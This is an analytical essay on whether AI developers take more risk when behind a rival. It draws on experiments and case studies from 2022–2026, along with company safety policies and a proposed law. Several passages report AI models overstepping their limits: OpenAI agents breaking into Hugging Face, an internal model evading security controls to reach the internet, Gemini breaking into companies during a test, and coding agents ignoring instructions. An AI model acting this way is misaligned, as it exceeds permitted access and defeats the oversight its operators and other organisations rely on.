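Professional tournaments have higher stakes, and their competitors have years of practice. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Before each lift, weightlifters have to announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier weight earns a better score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely, so the announced weight directly measures how much risk the athlete chose.

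Athletes took more risk when they were behind, unless they were far behind. Moving from first to sixth place raised the announced weight by 1.8 kg, about half the normal increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place the effect shrank, and below 17th place athletes took no more risk than the leader. This fits the idea that followers gamble when they have a realistic chance of catching up.

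An athlete in sixth place was at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight than the same athlete in first place. Genakos and Pagliero think the most likely explanation is that athletes perform worse under pressure. If the same is true of developers, a leader could choose a cautious plan and still make more mistakes carrying it out.

Not every tournament shows the same pattern. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examines a natural experiment in which professional teams competed over two stages from unequal starting positions. The data didn't support the theoretical prediction that the team behind would take more risks at the end because it had nothing to lose. The weightlifting study has the advantage of directly observing the chosen risk, which researchers often have to infer from results. Still, the conflict is a reason not to treat risk-taking by followers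 as a general rule.

### Patent races in the laboratory

Laboratory patent races measure how much players invest, so they can test whether followers give up but not whether they cut safety. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, paired players chose no, low or high investment in each round of a race to a fixed level of knowledge. Progress didn't depend on luck, and when both players invested, each gained an extra point of knowledge from the other's work. The theory predicts that tied players will invest as much as they can. Once the gap reaches two points, the follower should stop investing and the leader should drop to low investment.

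As predicted, players invested the most on average when tied, less when leading and the least when following. Players who started ahead won more often, and players wasted more money in races that began with a tie. But players moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session, after practising on earlier races, and a company racing for a new technology may get no such practice.

Followers were more persistent in an earlier experiment. *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers' model, in which the leader should invest more than the follower. Leaders didn't invest more than followers that were fairly close behind, and the size of the gap mostly didn't have the predicted effect. One likely reason for the difference is that a follower in Zizzo's race could hope for a lucky discovery, while a follower in Kassab and Xie's race could be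 certain that it wouldn't catch a determined leader. AI research is uncertain, so Zizzo's result is probably the better guide to whether an AI developer a few months behind will give up.

Kassab and Xie review other experiments relevant to leads. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger competition in the product market raised research spending by firms that were level with their rivals but lowered it among those behind. Silipo (2005) let players choose whether to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish. Close rivals may therefore find it easy to agree to cooperate but hard to keep cooperating near the finish, when it matters most.

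### From players to companies

The AI race experiment differs most from the models of dangerous races in who suffers the harm. A participant who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings of a few pounds, whereas a disaster in the models usually harms everyone in the race.

Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time even though they bore the whole loss from a setback, so companies that bear only part of the harm might be even less careful. But players lost nothing when a rival had a setback, so the experiment couldn't test whether fear of a rival's disaster leads people to support shared limits or to rush to win first.

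An experiment with private harm may still be informative, since Stafford and colleagues' main results also hold for private harm, and Han and colleagues report that theirs don't change when the players share the harm. But nobody has shown that real people would behave the same way in both cases. An experiment could test this directly by making the setback wipe out both players' earnings.

In the AI race experiment, players could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than their rivals, so the effect of being behind is mixed up with the effect of being a more cautious player. Companies fall behind because they have fewer chips, lose researchers or make a bad technical bet. A better test would also give some players a random head start, as patent-race experiments do.

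The finding most likely to apply to AI developers is that people respond to what their rival has just done. If that is also true of executives, one company's decision to skip a test could spread to others that did not want to take the risk. But participants saw each of their rival's choices on screen, while a company usually has to guess how much testing a competitor did before a release. It might therefore copy a shortcut that its rival never took.

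## Checking the predictions against what companies did

A rival's launch is only one of many reasons executives might release an AI model this month rather than next. Anyone checking whether companies behave as the theoretical models predict has to work from launch dates, leaked memos and what people said at the time.

### Five questions for each episode

Asking the same questions every time makes it harder to pick out only the facts that fit a theory.

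1. What lead became visible, and when?
2. What did the company change: the date of a release, the power of the system, or the safeguards around it?
3. How soon did the change come?
4. What did the people involved say about their reasons, and when did they say it?
5. What else could explain the change, including plans from before the lead became visible?

The second question matters because an early release isn't necessarily risky. Releasing a chatbot two weeks early reduces safety if the company skips testing for dangerous abilities, but not if it only skips polishing the chatbot's tone. News reports about AI races mostly cover dates. On the fourth question, a promise made before the event is better evidence than an explanation someone gives months later while defending the company.

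The models predict two patterns. A frustrated follower takes a risk because it is behind, and would refuse the same risk if it were level. A cautious leader holds back because its lead gives it time. An episode fits one of these patterns only if the gap influenced the company's decision, so it isn't enough that the company was behind when it hurried or ahead when it paused.

### Google after ChatGPT

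When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it was ahead of Google more in deployment than in knowledge. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had let only small groups of outsiders try it. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told a staff meeting in December that Google had similar abilities but more to lose if a chatbot made things up. He said Google was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup".

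Google's caution didn't last long. On 21 December the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new products, a "green lane" for faster ethics reviews, and a proposal to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the chatbot Bard on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch.

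Google changed its safeguards for Bard as well as the launch date. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that one employee had called Bard "a pathological liar" in internal discussions, and that Jen Gennai, who led the team reviewing AI products for harm, had overruled her reviewers' finding that it wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks, and that a group of senior managers had then approved a limited, experimental launch.

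Pichai said Bard would start with a lightweight version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and could therefore serve more people. Although Google accepted a less thorough review, it released a system much less powerful than it knew how to build, which in Stafford and colleagues' terms is closer to partial deployment than to a desperate gamble. The likely harm was also modest. When journalists spotted a factual error in Bard's promotional material, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, but nobody was hurt.

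Google had reasons to hurry besides its position in AI. It earned most of its money from search advertising, and Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day after Pichai's announcement. Google might have rushed out any product that protected its search business. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes Google as unprepared despite what should have been a years-long head start, which also suggests that Google was alarmed about losing customers to a technology it already had.

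Anthropic had also been holding back a chatbot. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because the technology was so new that Anthropic wasn't sure how safe it was. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, a week before Google opened Bard. ChatGPT may have prompted both companies to stop holding back, but Anthropic may just as well have released Claude because it had finished the safety work for which it delayed the release.

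### OpenAI and others after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI was still ahead, so this is a case of a leader seeing a follower catch up. A week later, shares in the chip company Nvidia fell 17% in a day as investors reacted to how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to have built the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that "we will pull up some releases". On 31 January OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, to free users as well as paying ones.

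OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1 came out, which looks like a leader speeding up, but R1 probably did not cause the timing. OpenAI had previewed o3-mini on 20 December, with a target of the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that the model was final and that OpenAI planned to ship it in about two weeks. It shipped exactly two weeks later.

Altman may have been thinking of other products. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published its safety report on 25 February. A company in a hurry might do that, but a late or missing safety report isn't a reliable sign of a reaction to a rival. In April, when there was no comparable scare, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report.

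R1 led OpenAI to reveal more of its models' reasoning. OpenAI had kept o1's full reasoning hidden, while R1 showed its own. On 31 January, Altman promised users on Reddit a much more detailed view and gave "credit to R1 for updating us". OpenAI released that view on 6 February, 17 days after R1 came out. In the same Reddit session, Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August it released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The change to the reasoning display is the best-documented reaction in any of these episodes, because Altman named the cause before OpenAI acted. The change didn't involve less testing, but showing more reasoning makes distillation easier, and American companies have since gone back to hiding it.

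Other companies reacted differently. Meta, a follower that another follower had passed, first tried to learn from DeepSeek, reportedly setting up engineering war rooms to work out its techniques, according to Arbel and Tokson. Amodei published an essay arguing that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual trend, and that the United States should tighten its export controls. The deployment models leave out the option of asking the government to slow a follower down, though Sytsma's simulations include restrictions of this kind.

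### OpenAI after Gemini 3

On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which led on many standard tests. On 1 December OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo that The Information and the Wall Street Journal obtained. He postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health, and moved people to making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro and 29 days after GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had come 97 days after GPT-5.

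Accounts of the timing differ. The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought the release forward from later in December, and the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in the works for a long time and that the code red wasn't the reason it came out that week. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can decide within three weeks to release a nearly finished model early, even though training and testing a frontier model takes longer than that.

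According to the reports, the employees wanted time to improve the model, and they give no indication that OpenAI dropped a safety test. OpenAI published safety results with the model. The episode therefore shows a follower working harder and perhaps releasing sooner, which fits Hörner's model, where a firm invests to avoid staying behind. It is much weaker evidence of a follower accepting more danger.

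On the day of the release, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's business less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January. If he was right, he had reorganized much of the company around an overestimate of the threat. The missile gap was a similar overestimate, but OpenAI found its mistake within two weeks because it could watch its own customer numbers.

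### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 the leading companies began to hold models back. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview for a limited group of partners working on cyber defence, and in June it made models of this class generally available, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”*, Amodei gave the February and June dates in an October post on X. He wrote that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

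Holding back a finished model needn't shrink a developer's lead in knowledge, as the catch-up models show. Anthropic may have made a real sacrifice, but it was mostly of sales, since it gave up four months in which it could have sold something that nobody else had. In his November essay, Amodei writes of giving up revenue and "substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, gives a rough idea of how long Anthropic's lead in exploiting software flaws lasted. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at this task. That was about eight months after Anthropic had Mythos, six months after its restricted release and four months after its general release. Measuring the Chinese lag from general releases would have given half the true figure, because Anthropic had delayed its general release out of caution. The lag also gave defenders some months to fix their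 software before a developer outside Anthropic's influence produced a comparable tool.

This episode comes closest to the cautious leader. Anthropic knew it was ahead, used the time for a specific safeguard and released the model when that safeguard was ready. Yet the evidence for its motives comes largely from Amodei, who listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Siegler mentions less flattering explanations that critics offer for the restraint of leading developers in general. These developers may lack the computing power to serve their largest models to everyone, want to limit their spending before a stock-market flotation, or hope to keep competitors out. A shortage of computing power would also predict a restricted release, but it wouldn't predict the choice of cyber defenders as the first users, which fits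 the safety explanation better.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have released the model in February if a rival had been level with it, since a tool that breaks into computer systems is dangerous regardless of how close rivals are. Showing that the lead made the difference would require evidence that Anthropic's managers had considered how long their lead allowed them to wait.

### OpenAI's pause and the shelved model

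OpenAI's restraint began with an accident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI paused again, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes this pause to an internal model that got round security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet. News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had halted GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns among its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

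Each step followed something OpenAI's systems had done, not a change in the gap. OpenAI also wasn't far ahead at the beginning of September, when the two leading models were about 2 points apart on the Epoch index, or less than two months. A leader that slowed down only when it had time to spare would have had little reason to slow down then.

The pause is still consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm's choice depends on the hazard as well as its lead. An incident doesn't change a company's lead, but it can raise the company's estimate of the danger enough to make slowing down worthwhile, even if the lead is small. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's 30 November statement that the company was making such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". OpenAI paused without knowing whether others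 would join, which in the model makes sense only for a firm that considers the danger very high. However, a pause of some weeks is a much smaller commitment than the model's permanent slowdown.

In the same statement, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". They gave no figure and didn't say what kind of cost they meant. They were arguing for shared standards that would protect cautious companies from falling behind competitors, and that argument is stronger if the cost is large.

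OpenAI seems mainly to have lost development time, since it stopped training and evaluation but not sales. At the index's usual pace, a developer that halted completely would lose a little under 0.3 points a week. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post guesses that OpenAI's safety problems slowed it by about six weeks this autumn. If that is right and all progress stopped, OpenAI lost about 1.7 points, or most of a 2-point lead. The loss would be smaller if some research continued during the pause.

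OpenAI probably lost some sales as well. Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Customers instead got GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks later. Even that range isn't a clean measure of the delay, because customers presumably got a better model than the one OpenAI had shelved.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, objected to the way companies were making these decisions. He told Fortune (2026) in early September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that the extra time should produce more serious controls. His point also matters for rivals, who are unlikely to join a pause if they don't know how long it will last and can't check that it is happening.

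### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision.

His reasons concern the speed of progress more than Anthropic's position. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. In November he mentioned the gap only to explain why six weeks was a serious sacrifice. Six weeks without progress would mean forgoing 1.6 to 1.7 points on the Epoch index at the usual pace, or about 2.8 at this autumn's faster pace.

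The actual loss should be smaller, because smaller-scale research continues. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site UA.News, reports that Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay that this research makes up for part of the delay. He also says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

Anthropic has given some detail about how it is using the time. The company says it has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Reassigning researchers should slow its capability work for longer than six weeks. But securing the weights also protects the company's lead, so a purely competitive company might also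 accept part of the delay.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. In the constant-speed illustration, where the leader gains 1.25 points a month, the wait reduces the leader's progress by a little over 0.1 points if the new model would have made research 20% faster, and by about 0.6 points if it would have doubled the speed. According to Lotz, Amodei considers the wait a small first step toward a limit on self-improvement.

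Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Anthropic may also have had other motives, because it had gone public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. A newly listed company could want to look responsible to regulators, though it would also want to avoid telling new shareholders that its next product will be late. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times events leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see.

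There is a case for seeing Anthropic as a cautious leader, but others make it more clearly than Amodei does. The commenter who estimated OpenAI's slowdown suggests that American companies became less worried about China once they had made distillation harder and their own models had begun to speed up research. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If they are right, the lead over China made the delay possible even though the lead over OpenAI was small or uncertain. Amodei puts the Chinese lag at 6 to 12 months, which is compatible with this, but he doesn't say Anthropic would have gone ahead if the lag had been shorter.

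### What rivals did meanwhile

Google kept releasing models. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the latest on 18 November. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. The first, Argon, had appeared around 1 October.

Google launched Neon 12 days before Amodei made Anthropic's delay public, so unless word had leaked, Google couldn't have been responding to it. So the dates don't support an account in which Google raced ahead while Anthropic stood still. Neon came out a day after GPT-6.2. Google could have moved the announcement by a day, but it couldn't have built the model in that time. The series had been under way since the beginning of October, so Google must have planned the model's development well before it knew about the delay, though this doesn't prove it had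 already settled on the 18 November launch date.

OpenAI's September pause is a slightly better candidate, since it became public just before the Gemini 4 series began. Again, a few days is too little time to build anything, so the pause could at most have influenced how quickly Google released models it already had.

Google also wasn't trying to take the lead with Neon. It placed the model between its larger Carbon and smaller Hydrogen models and advertised it as about three times as fast as Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost. Google reported that Neon came third on a broad index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google says Neon has the same protections against severe misuse as Carbon, so there is no sign that Google lowered its standards to take advantage of other developers' caution.

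In one respect Google behaved like the companies that were holding back, because it limited the cybersecurity version of Neon to trusted defenders under the Fairwind Program. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* calls Argon the most powerful of the four and reports that Google restricts it in the same way, but The Free Press Journal reports that Neon replaces Argon. Google may have copied the practice from Anthropic, which had limited Mythos Preview to cyber defenders in April.

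Amodei believes that companies copy one another's precautions. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. If the effect is as strong as he thinks, a leader's restraint could make its rivals more careful, which most of the formal models leave out. But he has an interest in the theory, because it justifies building frontier models, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Google could also have restricted its cyber models for its own reasons. In September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May.

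Microsoft and Amazon behaved more like the followers that give up in patent-race models. In August, Siegler noted that both chief executives had said they could accept others leading at the frontier, and that both companies mainly wanted to direct customers to the models that suited their needs. Both still had teams trying to build frontier models, so neither had dropped out entirely. They are also large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit if either one wins. In Stafford and colleagues' terms, their enmity is low, which gives them little reason to gamble.

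### The episodes side by side

| Episode | Lead that became visible | What changed, and how soon | What else could explain it | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google after ChatGPT | OpenAI's lead in deployment, 30 November 2022 | Faster reviews within two months; Bard announced after 68 days and opened after 111, with a small model | Microsoft's threat to Google's search business | Frustrated follower, in a mild form |
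| OpenAI after DeepSeek-R1 | A shrinking American lead, 20 January 2025 | More of the model's reasoning shown after 17 days | Little, because Altman named R1 as the cause; o3-mini was already on schedule | Neither |
| OpenAI after Gemini 3 | Google's lead on many tests, 18 November 2025 | Staff moved to ChatGPT after 13 days; GPT-5.2 released after 23 | The model was already far along | A follower working harder, with no known cut in safety |
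| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own lead, known internally from February 2026 | Partners only from April; general release in June | A shortage of computing power; the danger of the model itself | Cautious leader |
| OpenAI's pause and GPT-6.1 Astra | None; OpenAI was slightly ahead in September 2026 | Training paused and a release shelved within the month | Security incidents and unauthorized behaviour by its models | Neither |
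| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None; its position relative to OpenAI was unclear | At least six weeks' delay from November 2026 | The normal training cycle; the flotation | Possibly a cautious leader towards China |
| Google during the pauses | OpenAI's pause, public from late September 2026 | Four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks | A series already in development | Neither |

Only Google in 2023 seems to have loosened a safety review because it was behind, and the product was a weak chatbot that could embarrass the company. The follower in Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, risks a disaster that would hurt everyone. As far as outsiders can tell, no company in these episodes knowingly took such a risk, so the models' most alarming prediction remains untested. The prediction that a leader will deploy early because it fears a desperate rival is also untested.

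The pauses of 2026 were related to serious danger, but OpenAI's followed incidents and Anthropic's followed a judgement about the pace of progress. An assessor who knew only the size of the gap would have predicted neither pause. Knowing how the companies' latest internal models were behaving would have been more useful.

### Why the episodes can't settle the cause

A company that releases a model every few weeks, whatever its rivals do, will often release one soon after a rival by chance. In 2025 OpenAI released six major models: o3-mini, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For a random day that year, there is a 38% chance that one of these came out within the next 23 days. GPT-5.2's release 23 days after Gemini 3 is therefore weak evidence of a reaction. Altman's memo and the reports that OpenAI moved the date make a reaction more plausible. For Google in the autumn of 2026, with a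 new Gemini 4 model every two weeks or so, timing alone is even weaker evidence.

The choice of episodes also biases the comparison. People remember ChatGPT, R1 and Gemini 3 because rivals reacted visibly. Many other models have taken first place on some ranking without anyone declaring a code red, and a fair test would include all of them. The 2026 cases have the opposite problem. Companies announce the pauses they are proud of, but the theory is about developers that consider a pause and decide against it because a rival is close, and those developers would have no reason to tell anybody.

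Companies reacting to similar events can also appear to be responding to each other. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, mostly during tests. If several companies then become more careful, they may be copying the leader, or they may all have been alarmed by the incidents.

None of these cases shows what the same company would have done at the same time with a different lead. OpenAI comes closest, since it hurried in December 2025, when it was behind, and paused in September 2026, when it was slightly ahead. It had the same chief executive both times, and the contrast is what the theory predicts. But in those nine months its models had become far more capable, its agents had attacked another company, and its own researchers had raised concerns about a new model. Any of these could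 explain the difference, even if OpenAI's position relative to its competitors played no part.

Comparing companies has similar weaknesses. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused, while Google, which had been behind for much of the year, released its new series. That also fits the idea that a lead lets a company be cautious, but OpenAI had more reason for alarm too. Its agents had carried out a large, coordinated attack, whereas Gemini had guessed a password in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the others, according to KTVU.

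Better evidence would come from release plans that companies write down before they know what their rivals will do. If a company gave an outside evaluator its intended release date and planned safety tests, the evaluator could later check what changed after a rival's launch. Even a rough record can help. In the o3-mini case, a post by Altman from three days before R1 came out was enough to rule out the obvious explanation, that R1 prompted the release.

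Anthropic has already made one such commitment publicly by saying what would lead it to extend its delay beyond January. If a rival releases a clearly stronger model in December and Anthropic still extends the delay because its security work isn't finished, the gap probably isn't the reason for its decision. If Anthropic starts training on time with the work visibly incomplete, it will be reasonable to suspect competitive pressure. If the work is finished and no rival has released a stronger model, the outcome will fit both explanations.

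## Writing release rules and bargains that depend on the gap

A company can decide in advance how its rivals' progress will affect its own releases and publish that decision in its safety policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. Governments could also set rules that bind every developer, and two rivals could strike a bargain in which the leader gives the follower a reason to hold back.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

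Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied its precautions to the capability of its own models, regardless of how close its rivals were. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old commitment, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, moved the company's commitments about competitors into a separate appendix. Anthropic now promises a delay only if its leaders conclude both that the company is well ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is material. The news site Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead. Anthropic's leaders judge both conditions themselves, though they mostly see only what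 rivals have released.

The condition has probably survived later revisions. Anthropic described version 3.1, released in April, as making two minor clarifications. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the appendix under the same title. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists recent changes to the policy, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, but none about competitors.

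The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets OpenAI lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The change may apply only to the kind of risk that system poses. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's leadership decides, with advice from an internal safety group. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so these terms may have changed.

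OpenAI's clause requires evidence that is easier to gather than what Anthropic's requires. Anyone can see that a rival has released a system, and outsiders can test its safeguards, whereas Anthropic has to estimate how capable its rivals' unreleased models are.

### Arguments over conditional promises

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says Anthropic's main argument for the change was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would fall behind, less responsible developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

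GovAI also reports the argument that the new policy should make Anthropic more candid about what its models can do, because it removes an automatic penalty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

A third argument is that the old promise was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Commenters on the post disputed how conditional the earlier pledges had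 been. One quoted a promise to delay development "if needed", from an essay on such commitments, and thought it would be odd if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

A company that isn't in the lead can still cause a disaster, which weakens the collective action argument. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't depend on which company was ahead. A follower that pauses won't slow the leader, but it removes the danger from its own next system. The argument is stronger if the risk comes mainly from the developer with the most advanced system, as Fudenberg and Koh assume.

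The change also replaces one perverse incentive with another. Anthropic used to have a reason not to declare a model dangerous, and now it has a reason not to conclude that it is ahead. Avoiding that conclusion would be easier to justify, since a rival might always have a better model it hasn't released.

Promises that depend on rivals can also become empty. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a pledge Anthropic made in June to slow down if every rival did the same, and says it "never has to be kept" because some rival will always refuse. It gives little more credit to Anthropic's later decision to delay training on its own, since nobody outside saw the original start date and Anthropic decides when the safety work is finished. But it accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its flotation,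 where a false statement carries legal risk. A company that wants people to believe its promises could put more of them in such documents.

### When both firms think the other is close

Suppose two firms, A and B, each promise to pause if their own models become dangerous and they lead the other firm by at least 3 points on a capability scale. Both firms' models are already dangerous. A's best internal model scores 172 and B's scores 168, so A is 4 points ahead and ought to pause.

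Neither firm can see the other's internal model. The public models score 167 for A and 165 for B, and each firm assumes that the other's internal model scores 7 points higher than its public one. A therefore estimates B's internal model at 172, equal to its own, while B estimates A's at 174, 6 points above its own. Since neither firm thinks it has a lead, both can keep their promises without pausing.

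An outside evaluator with access to both firms could fix this by telling A that its lead is more than 3 points, without revealing anything else about B's model. But the pause would last only a little over three weeks if B gains 1.25 points a month, because A may start again once its lead falls to 3 points. A clause like this commits a leader to give up only the part of its lead above the minimum.

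If the firms really are level, better information doesn't help. Neither has a lead to give up, so if both have a clause of this kind, both can continue. They need a different promise, such as "we will pause if you do", and a way for each to check that the other has paused.

Clauses like OpenAI's, which let a firm weaken its safeguards in response to a rival, can also lead two firms to keep weakening their safeguards if each underestimates the other's. Suppose firms A and B both have safeguards at level 8 on a ten-point scale, but each thinks the other's are two levels weaker than they are. A believes that B is at 6, so it drops to 7. B then believes that A is at 5, so it drops to 6. A now thinks B is at 4 and drops to 5. At each step, the firm that drops believes its safeguards are still stronger than its rival's, as its clause requires.

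If the two developers could see each other's safeguards, neither would have had a reason to start. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts is therefore the most important part of its clause. The required public announcement also helps because it gives the rival a chance to correct the mistake before it responds.

### Amodei's proposed law

A law that applies to every developer can avoid these problems, because no firm has to work out whether it is ahead before obeying. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to agree.

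On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined an American law for companies at the frontier. They would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* explains that government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and that regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying he wants a law because only a law can "ensure widespread compliance".

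The proposal would also limit how fast AI can improve itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. Amodei accepts AI as a research assistant but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement.

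Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep pace. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

The longer wait would set a leader back more. At a normal pace of 1.25 points a month, a leader that waits 60 to 90 days would lose 0.5 to 0.7 points of progress if the new model would have made research 20% faster. If the model would have doubled the speed, the leader would lose 2.5 to 3.7 points, or two to three months of normal progress. Reuters reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But that figure includes help from older models, which Anthropic could keep using during a wait, so a single new model probably adds much less.

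Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of Amodei's 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits, because research continues with the older models.

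American rivals would all have to wait, so the law would probably leave the gaps between them much as they are, but Chinese developers wouldn't have to. If the American company sold its new model during the waiting period, a Chinese customer could use it for AI research before the company was allowed to. The company could prevent this by also delaying the release. Alongside the law, Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to foreign data centres, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to take advantage of the wait.

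The law would also need a way to tell safety research from capability research. Techtrenches.dev compares Anthropic's voluntary rule to the instructions its author gives coding agents, which the agents sometimes ignore. Evaluators inside the company could check what researchers use the new model for, but Mowshowitz says companies haven't given evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

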